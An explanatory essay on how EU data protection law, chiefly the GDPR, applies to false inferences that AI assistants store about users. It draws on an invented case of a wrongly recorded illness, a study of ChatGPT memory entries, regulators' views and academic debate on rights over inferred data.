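# Privacy and data protection law applied to inferences AI assistants make about users

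## The question and the rules it turns on

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people and gives those people rights over it. Many AI assistants keep notes about users from one conversation to the next, so that users don't have to repeat themselves. Some of these notes contain things the user never said, and some of those things are false. Europe's main data protection statute, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, was adopted several years before these assistants reached the public and has no provision on them, so a user who objects to a false note has to rely on general rules.

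In an invented example, Ana asks an assistant for low-salt recipes because her father, who has heart failure, is coming to visit. The assistant suggests a week of dinners and stores the note "User has heart failure." A month later Ana asks for a weekend route in the hills, and the assistant recommends a flat path by the river. From then on it advises her against hard walks. Ana is healthy, and everything she typed was true. The note may be a saved memory, which she can usually read, or a line in a background profile, which the assistant compiles from past conversations and may not show her in full.

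### Provided, observed, inferred and invented data

Regulators and scholars have sorted personal data by origin for some time. *The Concept of Generated Personal Data* (Matsumi, 2025) describes a 2011 World Economic Forum report that distinguished between data people volunteer, data organisations observe and data organisations infer. In 2014 an OECD roundtable considered a finer scheme that separated "derived" data, which come from simple arithmetic or sorting, from "inferred" data, which come from statistical correlations and are used to predict behaviour.

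Sources apply these labels differently. Custers and Vrabec (2024), in *Tell me something new*, count an age that a company calculates from a date of birth as inferred, although the calculation involves no probability and the OECD scheme would class it as derived. They add that the same age would not be inferred data if the person had typed it in. The classification depends on how the company obtained the information, whatever its content.

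The Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body of European regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, adopted a similar division in its *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016). The guidelines give a mailing address as an example of provided data, a search history or a heartbeat recorded by a wearable device as observed data, and a credit score or an assessment of a user's health as inferred data.

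These schemes classify data by origin and have no separate place for data that are false. For an assistant's notes, falsehood has to come in as well:

| Kind of data | How it arises | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | The user states it | She wants low-salt recipes; her father has heart failure |
| Observed | The system logs what the user does | She writes from a phone, mostly after ten at night |
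| Correct inference | The system concludes it from other information, and it is true | She will be cooking for her father |
| Wrong inference | The conversation gives it some support, but it is false | She enjoys cooking (she does not) |
| Invention | The conversation does not support it, and it is false | "User has heart failure" |

The difference between a wrong inference and an invention is one of degree. If Ana had asked for recipes suitable for heart failure without mentioning anyone, the same note would have been a wrong inference, one a human reader might also have made. But she mentioned her father, and the assistant attached a true fact about him to her.

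A prediction can be sound even if the predicted event never happens. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) describe a doctor's surgery whose computer places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. That label may be statistically correct even if the patient never falls ill. "User has heart failure", by contrast, is a statement about the present, and it is false if the user does not have the condition.

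Hardly any of these lines appear in the statutes. Custers and Vrabec observe that the GDPR does not explicitly distinguish types of personal data, though it does so implicitly. Some American state privacy laws, California's among them, are more explicit about inferences. In the GDPR, origin matters in only a few places:

- Article 13 lists what a company must tell people when it collects data from them. Article 14 has a separate list for data that the company obtained in some other way, and that list includes the source.
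- Article 15, on access, likewise entitles people to any available information about the source of data that did not come from them.
- Article 20 lets people take their data to another service, but only data that they "provided". The Article 29 Working Party reads that word as including observed data and excluding inferred data. On that reading Ana could move her own messages to a rival assistant, but could not insist on taking the note about her heart.

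The GDPR deals with the truth of personal data separately, through a duty of accuracy and a right to correction. Both apply to false data regardless of how it arose.

### The terms

European Union law defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", who is called the data subject. A person can be identified indirectly, through an account number or an online identifier, so Ana can be identifiable even if the assistant doesn't have her surname. Processing means almost any operation on personal data, including recording, storing, retrieving and using them. Whether the note is Ana's personal data depends on legal tests for when information "relates to" someone. If it is, then writing it, keeping it and using it to give advice about walks are all processing.

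The controller is whoever decides why and how personal data is processed. For a consumer assistant, this is usually the company that runs it. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as an assistant's maker may do when another business builds the assistant into its own service. Article 3 extends the GDPR to companies outside the Union that offer goods or services to people in the Union, whether or not those people pay.

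Ana's father is a data subject too. The assistant holds a true and sensitive fact about him that he did not provide. Ana breaks no rule by mentioning it, because the GDPR exempts individuals who act for purely personal or household purposes, but that exemption does not cover the company.

Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, preferences, reliability or behaviour. In its guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party divides the definition into three elements: some automation, the use of personal data, and the aim of evaluating someone. Human involvement does not necessarily rule out profiling. The Working Party also describes the results of profiling as "new" personal data that the data subjects did not provide themselves, and warns that the process is often invisible to them.

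### The duties of the company

Article 5 sets out principles for all processing of personal data, of which accuracy matters most here. Under Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and the controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The company owes this duty whether or not a user complains, but it need only make reasonable efforts to deal with errors. Whether data counts as inaccurate also depends partly on the purpose for which the company uses it. A false diagnosis that shapes advice about exercise matters more than an error in a note about favourite colours.

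The Article 29 Working Party says controllers should consider accuracy at every stage, including when they collect data, analyse them, build a profile and apply it to someone. Ana's case shows why the stages need separate attention. The assistant received her words correctly but made an error when it turned them into a note, and the error had an effect only when she asked about hills. Article 5(2) also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate its compliance, so a company cannot simply leave users to prove that its notes are unreliable.

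The company also needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The three most likely for a commercial assistant are the user's consent, necessity for performing a contract with the user, and the legitimate interests of the company or a third party, unless the user's interests or fundamental rights override those interests.

Regulators read "necessity" narrowly. The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of an online shop, which needs a customer's card details and address to complete a sale but does not need a profile of her tastes, even if the small print of the contract mentions one. The test is harder to apply to an assistant, since some people choose one partly because it remembers them. Under the guidelines, controllers relying on legitimate interests should weigh how detailed and comprehensive the profile is, how it affects the person, and what safeguards exist for fairness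 and accuracy.

The legal basis a company relies on affects which rights its users have. A user who withdraws consent can demand erasure if the company has no other legal ground. The right to data portability applies only where the basis is consent or contract. Outside direct marketing and research, the right to object applies only where the basis is legitimate interests or a public task.

Two further provisions apply only in certain situations. Article 9 prohibits processing data on health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and similar matters unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

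### The rights of the user

Ana has four main rights against the company. Requests to exercise them are normally free, and the company must tell her within one month what it has done about them, though it may take two more months if necessary.

**Access (Article 15).** She can ask whether the company processes personal data about her and get a copy of it. She can also find out why the company processes the data, who receives it and, where possible, how long the company will keep it.

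Under the **right to rectification (Article 16)**, she can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement of her own. If she disputes the accuracy of data, Article 18 lets her demand that the company suspend most uses of that data while it checks.

**Erasure (Article 17).** Ana can have data deleted on certain grounds, for instance that the company no longer needs them or has processed them unlawfully. Article 17 does not explicitly list inaccuracy as a ground, so to have a false note deleted, she would need to show that one of the listed grounds applies or rely on the company's duty under Article 5 to erase or rectify inaccurate data.

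Under Article 21, where the company relies on legitimate interests, she can object for reasons connected with her particular situation. The company must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The Article 29 Working Party says this test is stricter than the balancing test under Article 6, and that the company bears the burden of proof. If the company uses her data for direct marketing, she can object without giving a reason, and it must stop that use.

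Rectification and objection may suit different complaints. Ana can seek rectification because the note is wrong. If an assistant correctly guesses that a user has an illness, the user has nothing to rectify but may still want to object to the company using the guess.

### Who interprets and enforces the rules

The Court of Justice of the European Union is the final interpreter of the GDPR, and its interpretations bind national courts and regulators. Independent data protection authorities in each member state enforce the law day to day. They can demand information from companies, order them to correct or erase data, and limit or ban processing. For breaches of the basic principles or of users' rights, they can impose fines of up to €20 million or, for a business, 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

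The heads of these authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor make up the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Board publishes guidelines on how to apply the law and settles certain disputes between authorities. It succeeded the Article 29 Working Party and endorsed that body's GDPR guidelines at its first plenary meeting, according to the web page for the Board's *Guidelines on the right to data portability under Regulation 2016/679*. Those guidelines therefore still show how regulators interpret the GDPR, although the Court of Justice can interpret it differently.

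Large assistants have users in every member state, so most cases cross borders. Suppose Ana lives in Portugal and the company has its main European establishment in Dublin. She can complain to the Portuguese authority, but the lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which has that role for many large technology companies. The DPC sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the DPC does not accept a reasoned objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) decides the point, initially by a two-thirds majority, and its decision binds all these authorities.

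National authorities can sometimes bypass this procedure. In urgent cases, an authority other than the lead authority can impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. A company with no establishment in the Union has no lead authority, so each national authority can deal with it directly.

Ana can also sue the company in her own country and claim compensation for damage, including non-financial damage. If the competent authority does not handle her complaint, or tells her nothing about its progress for three months, she can take the authority to court. A non-profit such as noyb, the Austrian group that Max Schrems founded, can bring complaints on behalf of people like her.

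Ana's note raises these questions, in order:

1. How do assistants come to record such things about their users, and how often are the records wrong?
2. Is existing law enough to deal with them?
3. Is "User has heart failure" Ana's personal data, although it is false and she never said it?
4. Can she find the note, and can she have it corrected or erased?
5. Do the stricter rules of Article 9 apply to an illness that she does not have?
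6. Is the assistant profiling her, and can its advice about walks count as a decision under Article 22?
7. What have regulators and courts done about AI assistants so far?
8. How would the law of the United States or the United Kingdom treat the same note?
9. What would change for her under current proposals to amend the law, including the Digital Omnibus that the European Commission put forward in November 2025?

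## What assistants infer and store about users, and how often it is wrong

Suppose Ana asks an assistant for low-salt recipes because her father has heart failure. If the language model judges that the message contains something useful for later conversations, it writes a short note about her and sends it to a storage tool, which ChatGPT calls "bio". In this case, the note wrongly says that Ana has heart failure. When she asks about walks a month later, the system retrieves stored information that looks relevant and adds it to the text the model reads before replying. The model may then receive the note but not the original message about her father, which would leave it unable to detect the mistake.

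An assistant can also draw a note from many conversations at once. *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes a background process that goes through a user's past chats, writes an account of the user and keeps revising it without being asked. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This keeps the account up to date, but the revision is itself an inference. If a user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the account could wrongly say that she went.

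### Four places an inference can sit

A conclusion about Ana can exist in a saved memory, a background profile, a single reply or the model itself, and sometimes in several at once.

ChatGPT has had saved memories since April 2024, stored as separate items in a list. Users ask it to save some of them, and it adds others because they look useful. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, keeps short files sorted by topic. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude writes these files during the conversation, and users can open, edit or delete each one. An older version, which a few business customers still have, summarises their chats every 24 hours. Memory is on by default for Claude's consumer plans. Gemini, Google's assistant, stores instructions that users give it, such as a request for vegetarian recipes.

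ChatGPT's dreaming process produces a background profile. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the profile is written in continuous prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, whereas the older system kept bullet points. Users can open a summary, but OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that it may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". ChatGPT's memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

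Gemini has a similar feature. With Memory on, it refers back to a user's chats and uses them to "generate personalized insights" (Google, 2026). Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announced that the setting would be on by default there. heise online's *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features* reported a limited version for the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), also on by default.

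Some inferences need to last only for one reply. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice president, describes asking Gemini for his minivan's tyre size after connecting it to his photos and email. Gemini suggested all-weather tyres as one option and mentioned family road trips to Oklahoma, which it had found in his photos. It did not need to store any conclusion about his driving. Google's *Personal Intelligence* lists the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the places where this version is not yet available. But assistants everywhere make temporary inferences from the conversation itself. The reply stays in the chat history, where it may later be used to build a profile, so a passing guess by Gemini or ChatGPT can become a stored one.

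The fourth place is the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what the model writes. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on. Google does not train Gemini directly on users' inboxes or photo libraries. It does train on prompts and replies and, according to Venkatachary (2026) in *Building Personal Intelligence*, on the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that helped produce the replies. Woodward adds that Google first takes steps to filter or obscure personal data. The weights contain no entry under Ana's name that anyone could open. A single false note about a private person is unlikely to resurface from them, though models can sometimes reproduce text from their training. Whether each of the four places holds Ana's personal data is a separate legal question.

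Information that a user deletes in one place may remain in another. OpenAI and Anthropic tell users that a memory can remain after they delete the chat it came from. Google disconnects chats that human reviewers have seen from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes her own copy.

The companies also set different limits on what their systems may remember. By default, Claude does not store topics such as health, ethnicity, religious belief or politics. Users can switch these topics on, and Anthropic says in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that it will notify them each time Claude saves something about one. Claude does not store some other information, such as criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks. Google's Memory feature for Gemini may use sensitive information that users have provided in their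 chats. For connected apps, Google says that Gemini aims to avoid proactive assumptions about matters such as health.

Such limits filter notes by topic and don't directly affect whether they are true. If Claude's default worked as intended, it would keep both "User has heart failure" and the correct statement about her father out of Ana's memory, but it would allow a false note about her taste in music.

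### Age prediction and advertising

Companies make some inferences about users for their own purposes. OpenAI, for example, estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. *Ads in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals its model considers: the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, typical times of use, patterns of use over time and the general topics the user discusses. Ana's habit of writing after ten at night could therefore count as evidence of her age. OpenAI uses the estimate to decide, among other things, who sees advertisements. Such an estimate resembles a background profile, but it covers only whether the user is under 18.

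OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, for users of its free plan and its low-cost "Go" plan. If a user has personalised ads on, ChatGPT can use past chats and memories to choose them. Users can view and delete the list of topics it keeps for this purpose. Advertisers receive totals of views and clicks, and OpenAI says they never see chats or memories. It also says it does not place ads near conversations about sensitive topics such as personal health.

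The arrangement is narrower in Europe so far. Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reported the launch on 21 August, but OpenAI's help page excludes the European Economic Area and Switzerland from personalised ads at first. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* says that, before personalisation begins, OpenAI selects ads using the current topic, a rough location and the type of device, and asks users to opt in before it uses anything more. On these terms, Ana might see an ad for cookware beside her recipes, but the stored note about her heart would not be used to select it. The legal effect of age prediction and advertising depends on the rules on profiling and automated decisions.

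### What ChatGPT had stored

The fullest evidence on what assistants' memories actually contain comes from people who used their right of access under the GDPR. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 ChatGPT users who had requested copies of their data and donated them for research. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. Nearly three-quarters were men.

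The data included a record of each time ChatGPT called its "bio" tool to update a memory. Dash and colleagues used these records to find 2,050 memory entries, which belonged to 65 of the 80 participants. The entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, or about one entry for every eleven messages.

The researchers found explicit user requests for only 84 of the entries, or 4%. They searched the messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". The words they list are English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. Even if there were five times as many requests, ChatGPT would still have created four in five entries without being asked. OpenAI later wrote in *Dreaming* that saved memories relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip, which is hard to reconcile with this finding.

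Psychological content appeared in 52% of the entries. The researchers had OpenAI's model GPT-4o classify it using a scheme from psychology that sorts mental states into seven categories, including desires, intentions, emotions and beliefs. Some of the content is intimate, such as an entry recording that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". Much of it is probably more ordinary, since 73% of the psychological entries recorded a desire, a category that includes any preference or goal. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries.

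GPT-4o also labelled the entries using the GDPR's definitions. It classed 28% as personal data, which seems low given how broad the legal definition is. It classed only 7%, or about 140 entries, as special category data, but 54% of participants had at least one such entry. Health was the most common subject, and 35% of participants had health information in their memories. These figures are approximate. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 entries, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time.

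At the time, OpenAI said that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues concluded that practice fell short of this policy, and their data support this conclusion. Even if all 84 detected requests had concerned sensitive matters, they would not account for about 60 of the sensitive entries. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was telling users on its help page that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it".

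ChatGPT could have drawn many more such notes from the messages. Robin Staab and colleagues opened this line of research in 2023 by showing that language models could guess traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments. Dash and colleagues studied a related question by training three smaller, openly available models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, with some versions trained on about 87 examples and others on ten. Two of the researchers judged one model's notes highly similar to ChatGPT's own in 78% to 84% of cases. The researchers then had the imitations take notes on every message, including those for which ChatGPT had taken none. The share of notes with personal data rose from 28% to 32–35%, and the share with psychological content rose from 52% to 55–59%.

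They also built a tool, Attribution Shield, that rewords a message before the user sends it. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis", for example, into a question about strategies for quitting. In a test on 36 messages, GPT-4o judged that at least 94% of the new versions tied the subject less closely to the user, and ChatGPT's answers stayed much the same. An assistant can evidently do much of its work without knowing whom a question is about. Rewording gives less protection against a system that treats any question as a sign of the user's own condition, as Ana's assistant did.

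### How far the conversations support the notes

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o grade, on a five-point scale, how faithful each entry was to the user's conversation and earlier memories. The percentages below are theirs, and the counts are calculated from those percentages and the total of 2,050.

| Support for the entry | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---:|---:|
| The user stated it, or it paraphrases or summarises what the user wrote | 77% | 1,580 |
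| It follows logically from what the user wrote | 14% | 290 |
| Weak support | 5% | 100 |
| No support | 4% | 80 |

When a participant asked for cheap meals that would give more energy, ChatGPT noted that he wanted to improve his energy levels through diet. GPT-4o graded this note as logically inferred. Another participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana." This counted as weakly supported. Most people who write such a message probably do like the band, but someone who doesn't might write the same words when choosing music for a brother's party, and the note would then be a wrong inference rather than an invention.

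About 180 entries received one of the two lowest grades, or nearly three for each person who had any. Some of these entries may be true, because they got a low grade when their source was an uploaded file that the grader could not see. In one case, a user attached a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT noted the user's name. Nothing in the message itself supported the name, but ChatGPT may well have copied it correctly from the file.

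An entry with a high grade can still be false, because the grader compared entries with what users had written and could not check them against users' lives. If a novelist types "I have diabetes" while trying out a line of dialogue, the assistant could store a note that the novelist has diabetes, which would be false but fully grounded in the text.

The study compared each memory with earlier memories as well as the user's words. Its most favourable figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, depends on this and comes from a count of matching words. On average, 84% of the words in an entry appeared somewhere in the combined material, but only 63% appeared in what the user had written in the same conversation, and 47% in the message that prompted the entry. Dash and colleagues take the difference as a sign that old memories may influence new ones. If so, errors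 could support one another. Once an assistant has recorded that Ana has heart failure, a second note that she avoids hills because of her heart would look well founded. The effect on the grades seems to have been small, however, with an average of 4.25 out of 5 when earlier memories were included and 4.11 with the conversation alone.

According to the researchers, the model that did the grading had also held the original conversations, so it was grading its own notes. Two of the researchers checked 50 graded entries and agreed with it about 94% of the time, which makes a strong bias in its own favour less likely. The participants were few and came mostly from two continents.

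The study's age matters more, because it covers saved memories and OpenAI has since begun moving users to the profile that dreaming produces. The study's figures may not apply to that system.

### Errors the companies report

OpenAI has published scores for the new system. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%. These scores don't measure how often the system invents attributes. In the recall test, for instance, ChatGPT succeeds if it correctly uses a fact that the user has mentioned, such as which camera she owns. A system could do so every time and still add an illness that nobody mentioned. The long-term score is more relevant, since a memory that was once true can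 become false over time, and ChatGPT still fell short on about a quarter of that test.

Google gives no error rates for Personal Intelligence, but it describes the system's known faults in unusual detail. Venkatachary writes that in testing the system sometimes attributed a family member's interests to the user. It might conclude from a receipt for concert tickets that a user enjoys heavy metal, when the tickets were a birthday present for his brother. Woodward gives the example of a father who has hundreds of photos taken at a golf course but is only there because of his son. Gemini may assume that he loves golf. Ana's assistant made the same kind of error when it attributed her father's illness to her, but she had said explicitly that the illness was his, whereas the receipt and photos may not have shown whose interest they reflected.

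Other faults on Google's list come from missing or misread context. The system can mistake a mother for a grandmother, suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner, or treat a book as read when the user returned it the day after buying it. It can also miss a correction, especially an ambiguous one. A user who says "I don't usually eat steak" may get another steakhouse recommendation a week later.

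## Three views on whether existing law is enough

Lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR can deal with a false note such as "User has heart failure". Some campaigners believe that the law already covers such notes and that authorities only need to enforce it, and European regulators have come close to this view. Several academics reply that the law covers inferences in name but gives people weak rights over them. Other critics, for various reasons, doubt that data protection law is the right tool. Much of this debate began before assistants had memories and concerned credit scores, exam marks and what chatbots write about strangers, so parts of it don't fit the notes an assistant keeps about its own user well.

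### The law is sufficient and needs enforcement

The argument starts from the GDPR's definition of personal data, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person and doesn't require the information to be true. As Custers and Vrabec point out, a right to correct inaccurate personal data would be pointless if inaccurate data were not personal data. By this reasoning, a company that writes, keeps and uses a false note about Ana is processing her personal data and must take every reasonable step to correct or erase it, whether a clerk or a language model made the mistake. *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* (2025) cites the Court of Justice's *Google Spain* judgment for the point that all processing of personal data must comply with the accuracy principle, though member states can make some exceptions.

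In a complaint about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer, noyb (2025) applied the argument to a chatbot's reply. It argued that OpenAI broke Article 5(1)(d) because the reply was false and OpenAI had not taken every reasonable step to prevent that. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own terms, in which the company warns that output may not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts" because of the "probabilistic nature of machine learning". OpenAI presents this as fair warning to users, but noyb treats it as an admission that the model cannot comply with the law. In noyb's view, a company whose product cannot meet a legal duty has to change the product.

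In its complaint, noyb infers a breach from a false reply with little argument. Article 5 requires only reasonable steps, but noyb does not show which step OpenAI neglected. It asks the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the reply and to "fine-tune" the model (train it further) until it stops producing false results about the man, but does not explain how well that would work.

The gap is easier to fill for stored notes. Dash and colleagues had a language model compare ChatGPT's memory entries with users' conversations, and a company could run a similar check before saving a note. The check would miss some errors, but it should catch a note that says Ana has heart failure, because she wrote that her father had it. A company that skipped such an easy check would find it hard to argue that it had taken every reasonable step.

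### The ChatGPT taskforce

European regulators faced similar questions in 2023, when several national authorities were investigating ChatGPT at once. OpenAI had no establishment in the Union at the time, so no lead authority could take charge. The EDPB therefore set up a taskforce to coordinate the work. The taskforce's report appeared on 23 May 2024. *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes it as the Board's first official document on how the GDPR applies to AI.

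The taskforce concluded that OpenAI had to comply with the accuracy principle whatever the purpose of the training. It accepted that the company's purpose, which affects how accurate data must be, was to train ChatGPT and not necessarily to provide correct information. But it also found that users are likely to take ChatGPT's outputs "as factually accurate", a finding quoted in The Express Tribune's *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*.

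The taskforce then dealt with two likely defences, the first of which is the disclaimer. According to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, it wanted companies to tell users explicitly that generated text "may be biased or made up", because such warnings prevent misunderstandings. But a warning only changes how far people believe a false statement and doesn't correct it. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) quotes the taskforce's finding that these warnings are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

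The taskforce rejected the other defence, that nobody knows how to stop a language model from making things up. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the point, technical difficulty does not release a company from the duty of accuracy. The taskforce connected this with Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires companies to build data protection into a system when they design it, so a company cannot use a known fault in the technology it chose as an excuse.

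The taskforce's fairness principle that companies "should not transfer the risks of the enterprise to data subjects" is also relevant to memories. The taskforce had in mind terms of service that make users responsible for what they type into a chat, but the principle would also count against a company that stored notes without checking them and left users to find the mistakes. Ana can open her saved memories and delete the one about her heart, but she has no reason to look until the assistant starts steering her away from hills.

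It is unclear how far the report can be relied on, since it sets out preliminary views and is not formal guidance. The taskforce described its findings as a "common denominator" among national authorities whose investigations were still open. The findings cover November 2022 to February 2024, before ChatGPT's saved memories became available in April 2024.

The taskforce also never said what would be enough. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) calls the remedies it hinted at "timid", since they consist mostly of telling users how the system works and warning them about errors. That is a little harsh, because the taskforce's report itself said such warnings were insufficient, but the report proposed nothing more demanding. Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner, asked OpenAI to delete its GPT models because he thought that filters on prompts and replies could not satisfy the rights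 to correction and erasure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats regulators' acceptance of filters as a concession to what is technically possible. It says "the open doctrinal question of this decade" is whether a filter can ever satisfy the accuracy principle.

A saved memory avoids much of this difficulty. It is a line of text in a database, so the company can correct it without retraining anything. The concession about purpose also does not apply, because a memory is meant to give the assistant correct facts about the user. The case for relying on existing law is stronger for memories than for the chatbot replies that noyb and the taskforce considered. Background profiles are a harder case. If Ana corrects the profile but the old chat about recipes remains, the process that compiles the profile could read the chat again and repeat the mistake.

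### The law covers inferences but protects them weakly

Oxford researchers Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They accept that the definition of personal data can include inferences, but they think it matters more which rights this classification gives people. They argue that people have some control over how companies collect data about them but very little over how companies evaluate it.

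They trace the problem to two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis behind the decisions on their cases. The Court held that facts about the applicants were personal data but the analysis was not, and added that the right of access is not meant for checking an authority's reasoning. In *Nowak* (2017), it took a wider view and held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments were both the candidate's personal data. The Court thought the candidate could use data protection law to correct errors such as mixed-up scripts, lost pages, or comments that failed to record what the examiner actually thought, but not to improve his answers afterwards.

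Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that people can correct the record of an assessment but not the assessment itself. This may be tolerable for permits and exams, because a court or an exam board can hear an appeal. Private companies often have no duty to offer an appeal. If a company concludes that a customer is unreliable, discrimination law may limit how it uses that conclusion, but usually no outside body will check whether the conclusion was right.

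The weakness takes a different form with each right:

- **Information.** When a company collects data from a person and has to inform her under Article 13, the inference does not yet exist. If the company later draws the inference itself, it has not obtained it from anyone else either, so Article 14 may not apply and it can avoid having to tell her.
- **Access.** A user can ask for a copy of the inferences a company holds, but the copy must not harm the rights of others, and those rights include trade secrets. In *YS*, the Court also allowed authorities to provide a full and intelligible summary instead of the documents themselves.
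- **Rectification.** Correction needs something to check the data against. A woman can confirm or deny a guess about her income, but "high-risk borrower" is a judgement, and nobody can yet verify that she will apply for a mortgage within two years.
- **Erasure and objection.** *Nowak* suggests that people can have assessments erased after a suitable time. Some commentators would let a company refuse because the inference was expensive to produce. The company can also defeat an objection with "compelling legitimate grounds", which the GDPR does not define.
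- **Challenging automated decisions.** Article 22 lets people contest certain decisions, but a challenge needs a rule that the decision has broken, and few rules limit what a company may conclude about someone.

Wachter and Mittelstadt object that the argument from expense would leave the right to erasure "an empty shell", since almost any business could make it. They also point out that the company may already have passed the inference to others. The company must tell those recipients about the erasure unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and after that the user has to pursue them herself.

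They make an exception for sensitive data. An inference that directly states someone's health or religion gets the same strict protection as if the person had disclosed it. Ana's note concerns her health, so by their account it would not get the weaker "economy class" protection for every purpose. They worry, however, that some commentators would apply the strict rules only to data that reliably reveal a sensitive trait, which could leave unreliable inferences without that protection.

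### What later work adds

Custers and Vrabec went through the same rights five years later, starting with the wording of each provision. Their results, somewhat shortened, are below. "Profiles" means categories into which a company sorts people.

| Right | Data collected from or about the user | Inferred data | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (Arts 12–14) | Yes | Ambiguous | Partially |
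| Access (Art 15) | Yes | Partially | Partially |
| Rectification (Art 16) | Yes | No | No |
| Erasure (Art 17) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restriction (Art 18) | Yes | Yes, through the right to object | Yes, through the right to object |
| Portability (Art 20) | Yes | Likely no | No |
| Objection and automated decisions (Arts 21–22) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "No" for rectification is hard to reconcile with an example in the same article, in which a company records John as female although he and everyone else regard him as male. Custers and Vrabec say that this is John's personal data even though it is wrong, and that he can use the right to rectification to correct it. Their example doesn't include how the company made the mistake. If it inferred John's sex from his taste in films, the example and the table conflict, and Ana raises this same conflict in her note.

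They are less pessimistic than Wachter and Mittelstadt about the duty to inform people. They suggest that a company which generates data has arguably obtained it from itself, so Article 14 would apply. They also cite guidance from the Article 29 Working Party that a company planning to create inferred data must disclose that purpose, and the categories of data, when it collects the original information. This narrows the loophole, although a general statement that an assistant "may infer health information" would hardly tell Ana what the assistant had inferred about her heart.

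Custers and Vrabec also doubt that either judgment should settle how the rights apply to data that algorithms generate, because both cases concerned paper files and human assessors. They favour interpreting each right according to its purpose. On the narrowest readings, a request mostly returns facts that the user supplied and already knows.

Matsumi's 2025 draft starts earlier, when the data are generated. One of his examples is a US murder investigation. In 2017, detectives sent DNA from a 1990 crime scene to a company that claimed it could predict a face from DNA, and then published the predicted face. In 2020, one of the detectives asked for the face to be run through facial recognition. The DNA came from one person, but the picture could bring suspicion on anyone who resembled it, and Matsumi asks which of these people the data are about. Ana's note has a similar history because it began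 as a fact about her father.

Matsumi accepts that existing definitions can cover generated personal data, but he objects that treating it like collected data strains the concept of personal data, transparency and the right to rectification. He wants the law to recognise generated personal data as a distinct concept and to set rules for how companies may generate it, a step he considers necessary but not sufficient. Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new "right to reasonable inferences".

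These criticisms are persuasive for many of the things an assistant might conclude about a user, but less so for something it made up. Wachter and Mittelstadt doubt rectification mainly because, in the cases they discuss, nobody can verify the inference and the parties' interests conflict. A doctor, however, can establish whether Ana has heart failure. And while a bank has its own reasons for judging a borrower and need not accept her opinion of herself, an assistant's maker gains nothing by insisting that a healthy user is ill. Wachter and Mittelstadt themselves say that the Court might allow people to correct inferences where the relationship is not adversarial.

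They also read *Nowak* more strictly than its text requires. They quote in a footnote the Court's statement that an examiner's comments may be "subject to rectification or erasure", but discount it because of the examples the Court gave.

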